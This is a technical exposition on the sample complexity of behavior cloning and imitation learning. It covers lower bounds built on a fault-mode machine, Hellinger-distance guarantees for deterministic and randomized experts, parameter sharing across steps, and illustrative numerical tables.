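| N | H | Smallest possible average gap on the machine | Upper bound for any problem with 22 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 16.5 | 40.9 |
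| 10,000 | 50 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.84 | 4.09 |

Both columns nearly quadruple when the horizon doubles, and shrink by a factor of about ten with ten times as many demonstrations. Most of the remaining difference between the columns comes from having only two actions, which lets the learner guess correctly half the time. With many actions, many states and N well above SH, the two columns converge, including their constant factors.

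The figures also give a range for the number of demonstrations to plan for when nothing else is known about the problem. With 22 states, two actions and 50 steps, about 10,300 demonstrations are enough to guarantee an expected gap of at most one unit, and no method can guarantee this with fewer than about 4,600. Ignoring the hidden constant and setting SH²/N equal to one would give 55,000, more than five times the number that suffices.

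### Why asking the expert does not help here

An interactive learner that always follows the expert collects the equivalent of N ordinary demonstrations. It can't do better on this machine, because pressing any other button trips the breaker and leaves it in a state with nothing to learn for the rest of the episode.

The learner also cannot seek out codes it has not yet seen, because the machine draws every code from the same distribution, whatever codes came before. Over N episodes, the learner sees at most N codes at any given minute, and fewer if it has tripped the breaker in some episodes. Each rare code is at least as likely to go unseen as in the offline setting, so the gap of 4.4 units is still a lower bound.

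DAgger and other methods that query the expert therefore cannot improve on behavior cloning's rate in the worst case, when data is counted in episodes. Rajaraman and colleagues caution that this does not make behavior cloning the best method on the more structured problems found in practice. Mistakes in the machine are as hard to recover from as they can be in any environment (its recoverability μ is H), and queries can help more where the learner can recover from its mistakes.

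The lower bound also relies on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner that knew the transition probabilities would need no demonstrations to avoid the buttons that trip the breaker.

### A separate rule for every minute

The instance is odd in that a code's correct button can change from minute to minute without any pattern. For example, the correct button for code 7 may be green at minute 12 and red at minute 13. The quadratic rate depends on this. If each code had the same correct button throughout the shift, the learner could pool its observations from all minutes and learn about each code from 50,000 draws instead of 1,000. The chance of missing a given rare code would then fall from 37% to about 2 in 10²².

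One could compensate by making each code rarer, with probability 1/(NH + 1). The demonstrations would again miss each code with probability about 37%, but the learner would meet the codes H times less often. The gap would be of order SH/N, which is linear in the horizon. In the example, it would drop from 4.4 units to about 0.09.

So one of the two factors of H in the lower bound arises because the number of separate rules the learner has to discover grows with the length of the episode. Assuming this growth is reasonable for a task whose stages require quite different behavior, such as assembling a device from a fixed sequence of parts. It is less natural for keeping a car in its lane, where the correct response to a given view of the road hardly depends on the time elapsed.

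### Fewer demonstrations than states

The construction as described fails when N is less than S − 3, because the total probability of the S − 2 rare codes, (S − 2)/(N + 1), then exceeds 1. For example, with 22 states and 10 demonstrations, the 20 rare codes would each have probability 1/11, for a total of about 1.8.

This case can arise in practice. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares imitation with planning for robots that must perform many tasks, where 1,000 demonstrations spread over 100 tasks leave only 10 for each. Its appendix gives a corrected version of a related environment, in which the state never changes during an episode and S − 1 of the states are rare. Each rare state has probability equal to the smaller of 1/(N + 1) and 1/(S − 1), where N is the average number of demonstrations per task.

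The same repair works for the machine, with S − 2 in place of S − 1. Nothing changes when N is at least S − 3. For smaller N, each rare code has probability 1/(S − 2), and the routine code never appears. The probability that the demonstrations miss a given rare code at a given minute is then (1 − 1/(S − 2))ᴺ, which is at least 1/e, or about 37%.

With two actions, a learner that must guess this often has at least an 18% chance of tripping the breaker in every minute that the machine runs, so it earns less than 4.5 units on average, however long the shift. With 22 states and 10 demonstrations, each code has a 60% chance of being missing from the demonstrations, and the learner earns about 2.3 units out of 50.

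## Rich policy classes and a deterministic expert

In a finite state space, one of the two factors of H in the worst-case gap comes from having to learn a separate rule for every step. Few practical learners use separate rules. For example, a neural network that drives a car or writes text applies the same weights at every step, and it also has to act in states that no demonstration contains.

Foster and colleagues analyze behavior cloning for a learner that chooses from a policy class Π, which can be any finite set of policies. They assume that Π contains the expert's policy (the realizable case) and, for their first main result, that the expert is deterministic. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then has

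gap ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and the logarithm is natural. H does not appear, so longer episodes worsen the bound only if they raise the reward range R or require a larger class. The classical reduction gives a bound of order RH log(|Π|/δ)/N, which is larger by a factor of H.

### Estimating the distribution of whole trajectories

The learner assigns a probability to every action, and training minimizes the log loss. This loss is the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all N × H recorded state-action pairs. A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if the learner gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

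Minimizing it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, meaning that the learner picks the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. Under a policy π, a trajectory has probability

P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_H|s_H).

The starting and transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy the learner chooses, and the learner doesn't need to know them. Behavior cloning therefore estimates a distribution over whole trajectories from N independent draws. The steps within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way.

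To measure how close the estimate is, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q it is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

with the sum running over all outcomes x. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. Some authors, such as Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, put a factor of 1/2 in front, so constants differ between papers.

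For the same total variation distance, the squared Hellinger distance can be much larger when one of the distributions is deterministic. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have a total variation distance of 0.1 and a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01. A coin that always lands heads and one that does so 90% of the time also have a total variation distance of 0.1, but their squared Hellinger distance is 0.10. The squared Hellinger distance reflects how easily data can distinguish the coins in each pair. A single tail rules out the coin that always lands heads, while reliably telling 50% from 60% takes hundreds of throws.

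With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's distribution over trajectories satisfies

D²(learner, expert) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N.

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.02, whether the episodes have ten steps or ten thousand. The proof is short:

1. Fix a policy π in the class, and for each demonstration take the square root of its probability under π divided by its probability under the expert. Expanding the square in the definition of D² shows that this ratio averages 1 − D²/2.
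2. The demonstrations are independent, so the product of the N ratios has an average of (1 − D²/2)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−ND²/2).
3. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds its average by a factor of |Π|/δ with probability at most δ/|Π|. With probability at least 1 − δ, this happens for no policy in the class.
4. For the policy that the learner picks, the product is at least 1, because the expert's own policy was available and did not fit the data better. Hence 1 ≤ (|Π|/δ) · exp(−ND²/2), and taking logarithms gives the bound.

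This also holds for experts that randomize. Determinism matters only in the next step, which uses the closeness of trajectories to bound the lost reward.

### From trajectories to reward

Foster and colleagues connect the gap to the Hellinger distance through a probability, ρ. If one policy acts for a whole episode, ρ is the probability that the other would have chosen a different action in at least one of the states visited.

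**The gap between the expert's value and the learner's is at most Rρ.** Suppose the expert acts and, at each step, the learner samples the action it would take. Trajectories on which they agree at every step contribute at least as much to the learner's value as to the expert's. The remaining trajectories have probability ρ, and the expert earns at most R on each. The bound counts a trajectory with disagreements only once, however many it contains.

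**The value of ρ does not depend on which policy acts.** As long as the two policies agree, they choose the same action, so the next state has the same distribution under either one. The probability that they agree for all H steps is therefore the same whichever one acts.

Per-step error rates lack this symmetry. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state example with H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner errs on 0.1% of steps on the expert's states but on 10% of steps on its own. The probability of at least one disagreement in an episode is 10% in both cases. Counting episodes with a disagreement, rather than individual errors, therefore allows the proof to move from the learner's states to the expert's without adding a factor of H.

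**ρ is at most D².** The trajectories that contain an action the expert would not take have total probability ρ under the learner and zero under the expert. A trajectory of this kind with probability P under the learner adds (√P − 0)² = P to the sum that defines D², so together they add ρ.

Combining the three statements gives gap ≤ R · D² ≤ 2R log(|Π|/δ)/N. The published bound has 8 in place of 2 because Foster and colleagues go through another divergence in the last step.

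The last step, which uses the *squared* distance, fails for random experts because two independent copies of the same expert can choose different actions even though the distance between them is zero. For any expert, the gap is at most R times the total variation distance, which is at most D. If we know only that D² is at most 0.02, this bounds the gap by about 0.14R, compared with 0.02R for a deterministic expert.

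Foster and colleagues also show that no reduction of this kind can do much better. For any environment and any two policies, there is a reward function with range R under which the gap is at least R · D²/6. That reward may have to depend on the whole history of the episode, so the result does not rule out improvements for rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

### Where the classical argument loses a factor of H

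If every policy in the class is deterministic, there is an even shorter proof. A policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere in an episode with probability ρ fits all N demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−ρN). The chance that any policy with ρ above log(|Π|/δ)/N fits them all is therefore at most δ, so

gap ≤ R log(|Π|/δ)/N.

For deterministic policy classes, minimizing the 0-1 loss and minimizing the log loss both select from the same set of policies, those that fit every recorded action. The improvement therefore comes from analyzing episodes instead of steps, although Foster and colleagues attribute it to the change from 0-1 loss to log loss. The log loss becomes important when the class contains policies that randomize, such as a neural network that assigns a probability to each action.

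The classical proof combines two inequalities. The first says that the gap is at most RHε, where ε is the average error rate per step on the expert's states. This is tight when a bad episode contains a single mistake on the expert's path, as in the three-state example. The second says that ε is at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/N. This is tight on the machine with a rare fault mode, where a learner that picks the wrong rule errs at every step of a faulty shift. For a given class, no problem makes both inequalities tight at once. In the three-state example, ε is only ρ/H. On the machine, ε equals ρ, but the loss is only Hρ, not H²ρ.

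### Shared and separate rules

Whether H enters through the size of the class depends on how the policy changes from step to step. With parameter sharing, one set of parameters chooses the action at every step, and log|Π| can stay the same as episodes get longer. Without it, the learner picks a rule for each step independently. If there are |Π₀| candidates for each step, the class contains |Π₀|ᴴ policies, and the logarithm of its size is H log|Π₀|. Together with the two conventions for rewards, this gives four rates, up to constants and the dependence on δ:

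| | Parameter sharing | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards (R constant) | R log\|Π\|/N | HR log\|Π₀\|/N |
| Dense rewards (R = H) | H log\|Π\|/N | H² log\|Π₀\|/N |

The bottom right cell is the quadratic rate again. In an environment with S states and A actions, there are Aˢ deterministic rules for one step, so the bound becomes SH² log A/N. This matches the SH²/N rate for finite state spaces up to a factor of log A. A quadratic lower bound for policies with a separate rule at each step is therefore compatible with a linear upper bound for policies that use the same rule at every step.

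Take 20 states, 4 actions and H = 100. With one shared rule there are 4²⁰ policies, about a trillion, and log|Π| is 27.7. With 100 separate rules there are 4²⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 1,200 digits, and log|Π| is 2,773. For 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the bound R log(|Π|/δ)/N comes to:

| | H = 100 | H = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rule, sparse rewards (R = 1) | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Shared rule, dense rewards | 0.31 | 0.61 |
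| Separate rules, sparse rewards (R = 1) | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Separate rules, dense rewards | 27.8 | 111 |

Doubling the horizon leaves the top row unchanged, doubles the next two and quadruples the last. With dense rewards and H = 100, about 3,100 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most one unit for the shared rule, compared with about 278,000 for the separate rules. With the published constants, these numbers rise to about 25,000 and 2.2 million.

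Intermediate cases are probably more common than either extreme. If a robot's task has five 20-step phases that start at known times, and each phase has its own rule, log|Π| is 5 × 27.7 and the bound for dense rewards is 1.4 units. This is much closer to the fully shared case than to the fully separate one.

The bound of 27.8 units is quite loose. For the same problem, the missing-mass argument for finite state spaces gives an expected gap of at most 3.7 units. That argument uses the fact that most mistakes come after part of the reward has been earned, and it does not require distinguishing between the possible wrong actions. The general bound uses only the number of policies, so it applies to any finite class but ignores its structure.

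Parameter sharing also differs from using a rule that doesn't depend on time. Any time-dependent rule becomes time-independent if the state includes the current minute. In the example, this gives 2,000 states and leaves log|Π| at 2,773. Conversely, a rule may depend on time and still have few parameters. In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so the same state never occurs at two different steps. Reusing one table of rules at every step would therefore not help, but a language model can apply what it learns at one position to another because it uses the same weights for both.

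### What log|Π| means for real learners

A network with a million 16-bit weights can represent at most 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ policies, so log|Π| is at most about 11 million. With this value, the bound falls below R, the largest possible loss, only after about 11 million demonstrations, far more than people use to train such networks. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many demonstrations a network needs, but it is useful for comparing horizons. If the same network can represent the expert at H = 100 and at H = 1,000, log|Π| gives no reason to expect a larger gap at the longer horizon under sparse rewards.

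That condition may fail because longer tasks can require a more complicated expert. Even a fixed class can effectively become richer as the horizon grows. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) analyzes imitation for agents that work in a computer terminal, and counts two policies as different only if the training data can distinguish them within the first H steps. Policies that differ within 10 steps still differ within 100, so the number of different policies can increase with H but never decrease. For a finite class, this number never exceeds |Π|, so the bound by Foster and colleagues remains valid but may be loose for short episodes.

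Most practical policy classes have continuous parameters and contain infinitely many policies. Foster and colleagues handle them with a cover, a finite set of policies that approximates every policy in the class. The approximation must be accurate to within ε/H in log-probability at each step, because errors of that size can add up to ε over an episode. A class with d parameters typically has a cover whose log-size is about d log(H/ε), which grows only logarithmically with the horizon H. For classes that can't be described by a fixed number of parameters, the log-size may grow as a power of H/ε, and the best possible dependence on H is an open question.

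The advantage of sharing can also disappear under a different measure of distance. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, study the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability for a trajectory to the learner's. Minimizing the log loss is an attempt to minimize this divergence, yet their bounds on its estimation error are of order H log|Π₀|/N for shared rules and H log(H|Π₀|)/N for separate ones. They prove that the factor of H is unavoidable.

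In the machine example, suppose that the fault mode has probability 1/N, no demonstration contains it, and the learner gives the correct button a probability of 1% there. Every minute in fault mode then adds log 100 = 4.6 to the log-likelihood ratio, so the KL divergence is 4.6H/N. The squared Hellinger distance is at most 2/N, because a faulty shift contributes at most 2 even if the mismatch is complete. The reward the learner can lose in a shift is also bounded, by R, so the Hellinger distance gives a better guarantee on reward, while an analysis using KL divergence would make long episodes look harder than they are.

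### Linear experts

An earlier result already had the linear rate for one important family of policies. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, consider an expert who scores each action by a weighted sum of d known features and takes the action with the highest score. For a car, the features might describe how each steering command would change the distance to the lane markings. There may be infinitely many states. With probability at least 1 − δ, they bound the gap under dense rewards as follows, up to constants:

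- If the expert has separate weights for each step, the gap is at most H²(d + log(1/δ)) log N/N.
- If one set of weights applies to every step, the gap is at most H(d + log(1/δ)) log N/N.

The proof of the linear rate treats the sequence of H states as a single input and the sequence of H actions as its label. An action sequence's score is the sum of its scores at each step, so the highest-scoring sequence takes the highest-scoring action at each step, and the resulting classifier is an ordinary policy that depends only on the current state. With a known method for linear classification, the probability of at least one error in the sequence is at most of order (d + log(1/δ)) log N/N, and making errors in an episode reduces that episode's total reward by at most H.

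Replacing d with dH in the linear bound gives the quadratic bound, because one can stack the H separate weight vectors into a single vector with dH entries and set all features to zero except those for the current step. With 10 features and 100 steps, the learner has to estimate 1,000 weights instead of 10.

Rajaraman and colleagues also argue intuitively that sharing lets the learner pool the data from all steps, giving it H times as many examples and reducing its error rate per step by a factor of H. This is right if the steps are nearly independent, but not for the machine with a fault mode, where longer shifts add no information. Their theorem does not depend on this argument. Sharing reduces the probability of any mistake in an episode from order dH/N to order d/N, which is enough for the linear rate.

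Foster and colleagues describe their analysis as closely related. They extend the result from linear policies to arbitrary policy classes and obtain it for the log loss, which practitioners already use, instead of a special classification method.

### Removing the last logarithm

For infinite classes, even a logarithmic dependence on H may come from the choice of algorithm. Research on text generation has settled whether it does for deterministic rules. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) introduced a model in which the same deterministic rule produces each token from the text so far. The learner sees N complete texts of H tokens each.

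Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, judge the learner by the probability that it gets at least one token wrong. This probability is ρ, so multiplying it by R bounds the performance gap. When there are only two possible tokens, they measure the richness of the class by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. d is at most log₂|Π| and can be much smaller. For example, the class of rules that press red above some temperature and green below it has a VC dimension of 1, even if there are a million possible thresholds and log|Π| is 13.8.

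The 2025 paper showed that any rule consistent with the data has an error that grows at most logarithmically with H. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the dependence on H for every class of finite VC dimension, but their constant can be exponential in d. Altabaa and colleagues then achieved an error of order (d + log(1/δ))/N with a practical method that fits several rules to random resamples of the demonstrations and generates each token by majority vote. With δ = 5%, 12 rules are enough for texts of 100 tokens and 19 for texts of 10,000.

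The vote helps because different rules tend to fail at different steps. It is right at all H steps if most of the rules are right at each step, even if every rule fails somewhere. Altabaa and colleagues cite a 2026 lower bound by Li showing that, for some classes and some ways of choosing among the rules that fit the data, a single rule has an error of order d log H/N. Plain behavior cloning can thus be slightly worse than the best method on long episodes. For H = 10,000, log H is about 9.

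These results assume that the learner sees every intermediate token. Hanneke and colleagues show that if the learner sees only the last token, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class.

### Two states, two policies and the H/N limit

When the policy class has constant size and rewards are dense, the upper bound is of order H/N. Foster and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this rate. Their proof uses the machine that starts in fault mode with probability Δ and stays in its starting mode for the whole shift.

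The class contains only two policies: the expert for the version where green pays in fault mode, and the expert for the version where red does. The proof compares what a learner observes in the two versions:

1. Every press in fault mode is wrong in one of the versions, so the learner cannot do well in both unless its observations tell it which version it is in. In at least one version, its expected gap is at least (ΔH/4)(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between everything it observes over N episodes in one version and in the other.
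2. An episode can look different in the two versions only if it starts in fault mode. The squared Hellinger distance for one episode is therefore at most 2Δ. Adding up N episodes, with a factor of 7 to allow for learners that adapt their behavior as they go, gives TV² ≤ 14ΔN.
3. Setting Δ = 1/(56N) makes TV at most 1/2, and the expected gap is at least ΔH/8 = H/(448N).

The simpler calculation with Δ = 1/N gives the better lower bound, H/(8N). For the upper bound, a learner that picks a policy consistent with its data can make mistakes only if no demonstration starts in fault mode. Its expected gap is at most ΔH(1 − Δ)ᴺ, which is below H/(eN) for every Δ. With 1,000 demonstrations and H = 100, the worst-case expected gap of the best learner therefore lies between 0.0125 and 0.037 units.

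The limit also holds for learners that query the expert or know the dynamics, because neither kind of access lets them cause a faulty shift. It holds even though mistakes on this machine are easy to recover from (μ = 1).

If only questions are counted, and not episodes, a learner could get by with a single question on this machine by waiting for a shift that starts in fault mode. Foster and colleagues show that this does not work in general. Their machine has m equally likely starting modes, and green is rewarded in all of them or in all but one. The learner does not know which mode, if any, is the exception. If it queries the expert in at most m/56 episodes on average, its expected gap in the worst case is at least H/(8m). The class now has m + 1 policies, so behavior cloning with m demonstrations guarantees a gap of order H log m/m. Asking questions can therefore improve on behavior cloning's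 guarantee by at most a factor of order log m.

The lower bound concerns the worst case over all policy classes, so interaction can still help with a particular class. It can help considerably when the policy has separate rules for each step and mistakes are easy to recover from. But most practical systems share parameters across steps. For them, when the class contains a deterministic expert, keeping the gap linear in H is not by itself a reason to query the expert.

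## Experts that act at random

The linear guarantee for deterministic experts relies on counting any disagreement with the expert as a mistake, which no longer works when the expert randomizes. Suppose the operator of the machine with a fault mode tosses a coin every minute to choose a button in normal mode, where neither button earns anything. Two operators following this policy will almost certainly disagree at least once in a normal 100-minute shift, although the gap between them is zero.

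The learner therefore has to match the expert's frequencies instead of its individual actions, and this can take far more data. For general policy classes, the guaranteed gap shrinks like 1/√N instead of 1/N. (Where noise corrupts the demonstrations, as in the setting of Sriraman and colleagues, the learner has to match the clean expert instead, which is a different problem.)

### Why small preferences are expensive

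*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) gives a one-step example with two possible answers, a and b. In one version, only a earns a reward of 1, and the expert gives it with probability 1/2 + 2ε. In the other, the roles of a and b are swapped. A learner that gives each answer half the time earns 2ε less than the expert on average. To reduce this gap to ε, it must learn which answer the expert favors, which takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. For ε = 0.01, the expert favors one answer 52% to 48%, and the learner needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify it with 95% confidence, whereas one would be enough if the expert were deterministic.

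The difficulty disappears if the learner may submit two answers and keep the higher reward, because it can submit both a and b without looking at any data. Chakraborty and Ma prove that allowing a second answer reduces the number of demonstrations needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε for every finite set of candidate reward functions, however poor the expert.

### The variance of the expert

Not all randomness is costly. The coin tosses in normal mode have no effect on reward, so a learner gains nothing by reproducing their frequencies. Foster and colleagues measure the randomness that matters by the variance

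σ² = Σₕ E[(Vₕ(s) − Qₕ(s, a))²],

where V and Q belong to the expert, and s and a are the state and action at step h of an expert episode. The difference Q − V is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the expert's average choice in that state.

For log-loss behavior cloning with a policy class that contains the expert, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, up to constants,

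gap ≤ √(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/N) + R log N · log(|Π|/δ)/N.

If σ² is zero, only the second term remains, and it matches the bound for deterministic experts except for the factor log N.

To illustrate what σ² measures, suppose an expert runs a machine with a green button and a red button. The button pressed at the start of each block of K minutes sets the machine for the whole block, and later presses in that block have no effect. Green gives a reward of one unit per minute, red gives none, and the expert picks each half the time. Either choice moves the expected reward by K/2 from its average, so each block adds K²/4 to the variance. A shift of H minutes has H/K blocks, so σ² = HK/4. For H = 100, σ² is 25 if the expert chooses every minute and 2,500 if one choice fixes the whole shift.

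An optimal expert has σ² = 0 even if it randomizes, because it chooses only among equally good actions. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, make this quantitative for one-step problems with rewards between 0 and 1. If the expert's value is within Δ of the best possible, their bound for maximum likelihood is of order

√(Δ log|Π|/N) + log|Π|/N.

The two bounds are consistent because σ² is at most Δ in such problems. The variance of the reward in a given state is no more than its average squared distance from the best reward available there, and squaring a distance between 0 and 1 cannot increase it. Chakraborty and Ma prove that a learner restricted to one answer needs at least on the order of Δ/ε² demonstrations. Syed and Schapire were therefore right that good experts are easier to imitate, although their own bounds did not establish it.

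### How the proof works

Let A be the sum of V − Q over all steps of an episode, where V and Q are the expert's. The proof compares A's average under the learner with its average under the expert, using D², the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectory distributions. Behavior cloning keeps D² below 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N whether or not the expert randomizes.

1. **The gap is the learner's average of A.** This is the performance difference lemma. Under the expert, A averages zero, because in every state the expert's actions are on average exactly as good as its average choice. The average of A² under the expert is σ², since the terms from different steps are uncorrelated.

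2. **A change of measure bounds the difference between the two averages.** For any quantity f computed from a trajectory, the averages of f under the learner and the expert differ by at most √(2(E_L[f²] + E_E[f²]) · D²), where E_L and E_E denote those averages. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality after writing P − Q as (√P − √Q)(√P + √Q). (Foster and colleagues print 1/2 in place of the 2, which is too small for distributions with no outcome in common, but their theorem survives with the same leading constant.) With f = A, the bound on the gap becomes √(2(E_L[A²] + σ²) · D²).

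3. **The learner's average of A² still needs a bound.** A second change of measure shows that it is at most 2σ² + 2B²D², where B is the largest value |A| can take. The gap is then at most √(6σ²D²) + 2BD². The first term is the one in the theorem. But B could be as large as H times the largest single advantage, or H² under dense rewards, which would spoil the second term.

4. **Stopping early replaces B by something of order R.** The proof follows the running sum of V − Q and stops it when its absolute value first exceeds a threshold L, a constant times R log(1/ε). From that point it lets the expert take over from the learner. The stopped sum is never larger than L + R, so it can replace A in the previous step.

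Switching to the expert changes the value by at most R times the probability that the learner's running sum crosses the threshold. The probability of a crossing is at most ε under the expert and, by the change of measure, at most 2ε + 2D² under the learner. The change in value is therefore at most of order R(D² + ε), which the theorem's second term absorbs when ε is small, say 1/N.

The threshold can be this low because the reward collected so far plus the expert's expected remaining reward always lies between 0 and R. When the expert acts, the expected change in this total is zero at every step, and a bounded total with that property rarely makes many large swings. Foster and colleagues had to prove this for any expert, including a bad one.

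### Sparse and dense rewards

σ² need not grow with H, even though its definition has one term for every step. The variance of the expert's total reward is the sum of contributions from the starting state, the transitions, the rewards and the expert's choices. The contribution from the expert's choices is σ², so σ² is no larger than the whole variance. Foster and colleagues bound that variance by R², and it is in fact at most R²/4 because the total reward lies between 0 and R.

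Under sparse rewards with R = 1, σ² is at most 1/4 however long the episode is. If the size of the policy class doesn't change with H, the guarantee has no explicit dependence on H.

Under dense rewards, σ² can reach H²/4, which makes the bound on the gap of order H√(log|Π|/N). A fixed gap of ε then requires on the order of H² log|Π|/ε² trajectories, even with parameter sharing, compared with H log|Π|/ε for a deterministic expert.

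The requirement becomes linear in H again if no single action matters much. Foster and colleagues define the signed recoverability constant μ̃ as the largest value of |V − Q| over all states, actions and steps. Each term of σ² is at most μ̃², so σ² ≤ μ̃²H, and the leading term of the bound is of order

μ̃√(H log(|Π|/δ)/N).

With μ̃ constant, order H log|Π|/ε² trajectories suffice for a gap of ε.

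The ordinary recoverability μ counts only actions worse than the expert's average choice, whereas μ̃ also counts better ones. The difference can be large for a poor expert. Suppose the first button press of a 100-minute shift decides whether the whole shift pays 100 units or nothing, and the expert presses the right button only 1% of the time. The expert earns 1 unit on average. The wrong button earns 1 unit less than that, so μ = 1, while the right button earns 99 units more, so μ̃ = 99. Foster and colleagues leave open whether μ could replace μ̃ in the linear guarantee.

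### Three states, two policies and the σ/√N limit

The matching lower bound also uses the machine with blocks. The machine has three states: one for choosing, one for the green setting and one for the red. The expert chooses green with probability either 1/2 + β or 1/2 − β, and reward is given for either every minute on green or every minute on red.

If the expert chooses green in a share q of blocks and the learner in a share p, the gap is (q − p)H when green is rewarded and (p − q)H when red is rewarded. Choosing green too often can therefore be as harmful as choosing it too rarely. The learner never observes rewards, so it can't determine which error is harmless and has to match q.

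The N demonstrations contain NH/K choices, each of them a toss of the same slightly biased coin. Telling the two coins apart takes on the order of 1/β² tosses. When β is a small multiple of √(K/(NH)), the data do not reliably identify the expert, and the learner misses q by at least order β in one of the two cases. Foster and colleagues conclude that on at least one of the four combinations, with probability at least 1/8, the gap is at least of order

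βH ≈ √(HK/N) ≈ √(σ²/N).

By choosing K, they obtain this bound for every variance between H and H². With N = 1,000, H = 100 and a coin that is close to fair, a learner that copies the recorded frequencies typically misses the expert's value, in either direction, by the following amounts:

| Minutes per block, K | Choices in the data | σ² | Typical error in the share of green | Typical difference in reward |
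|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 25 | 0.0016 | 0.16 units |
| 10 | 10,000 | 250 | 0.005 | 0.5 units |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 0.016 | 1.6 units |

Interaction does not improve the rate, because the learner sees at most one toss per block whatever it does. Knowing the dynamics does not help either, since they are the same in all four combinations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives a related lower bound for discounted problems with linear structure. The number of expert samples in that bound grows as 1/((1 − γ)²ε²), which is H²/ε² with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) in place of H.

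### Why the average over datasets looks better

The machine with blocks has only three states, so Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for Mimic-Emp applies to it, and the expected gap shrinks like 1/N up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound of order 1/√N is on the gap for individual datasets, not the expected gap.

On this machine, Mimic-Emp's expected gap is zero after a single demonstration. The recorded share of green is an unbiased estimate of the expert's probability of green, so the errors average to zero across datasets. With K = H = 100, N = 1,000 and an expert whose probability is close to 50%, the learner still falls more than one unit short of the expert in about 26% of datasets and beats it by more than one unit in another 26%.

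The second set of figures matters to anyone who trains a single policy on a single dataset. The distinction matters less when the expert is optimal, because the learner can't beat the expert on lucky datasets to offset its losses on unlucky ones.

Foster and colleagues suspect that the fast average rate is peculiar to small, finite environments, where the learner can estimate every action probability separately and without bias. Suppose we change the example so that the policy class contains only two policies, which choose green 49% and 51% of the time, and the expert is the second. Behavior cloning picks whichever fits the data better, and with 1,000 demonstrations it picks the wrong one about 26% of the time. If green earns the reward, each wrong pick loses 2 units and no dataset produces a gain, so the expected gap is about 0.53 units. Copying the raw frequencies would make the expected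 gap zero, because overestimates and underestimates cancel on average, but knowing more about the expert has removed the overestimates. The argument for Mimic-Emp therefore does not carry over to ordinary behavior cloning, though a better learner for general classes may still exist.

### The policy class also has to describe the randomness

Besides adding variance, a random expert usually requires a richer policy class, because the guarantee assumes that the class contains the expert's exact action probabilities. For a deterministic shared rule with S = 20 states and A = 4 actions, log|Π| was 27.7. If the rule can randomize, Foster and colleagues bound D² by a term of order SA log(HN/δ)/N, where SA alone is 80.

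The increase can be much larger when many answers are correct. Suppose there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each, and the expert picks uniformly from some subset of the correct answers to each question. There are 1,023 possible subsets per question, so log|Π| is about 693 even if everyone agrees on which answers are correct. Joshi and colleagues argue that what makes an answer correct is often easier to describe than how a particular expert chooses among correct answers. They assume a finite set of candidate reward functions instead of a small policy class, and show that maximum likelihood can fail in this setting. Their learner doesn't try to reproduce the expert's distribution, and when the expert is optimal, it needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the logarithm of the number of reward functions.

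### Trajectories needed for a gap of 1%

On the example machine with a rare fault mode and a deterministic expert, a learner that fits its data loses more than 1% of H only if faults have a probability above 1% and no demonstration contains one. With 299 demonstrations, the probability of this is at most 5%. On the example machine where one random choice fixes the whole shift, a learner that copies frequencies needs about 6,800 demonstrations to keep its loss within 1% of H with the same 95% probability. To keep the loss within 0.1% of H, the two learners need about 3,000 and 680,000 demonstrations, respectively.

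The general guarantees show the same pattern. The next table assumes dense rewards, 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 5%. The values for a deterministic expert come from setting 2H log(|Π|/δ)/N equal to the gap. Those for an arbitrary random expert use the bound H√(2 log(|Π|/δ)/N), which has no hidden constants. The last row uses only the leading term of the variance bound, √(12σ² log(|Π|/δ)/N), with σ² = H.

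| Expert | H = 100, gap of 1 unit (1%) | H = 1,000, gap of 10 units (1%) | H = 1,000, gap of 1 unit (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Random, no further assumption | 198,000 | 198,000 | 19.8 million |
| Random, μ̃ = 1 (leading term) | 11,900 | 1,200 | 119,000 |

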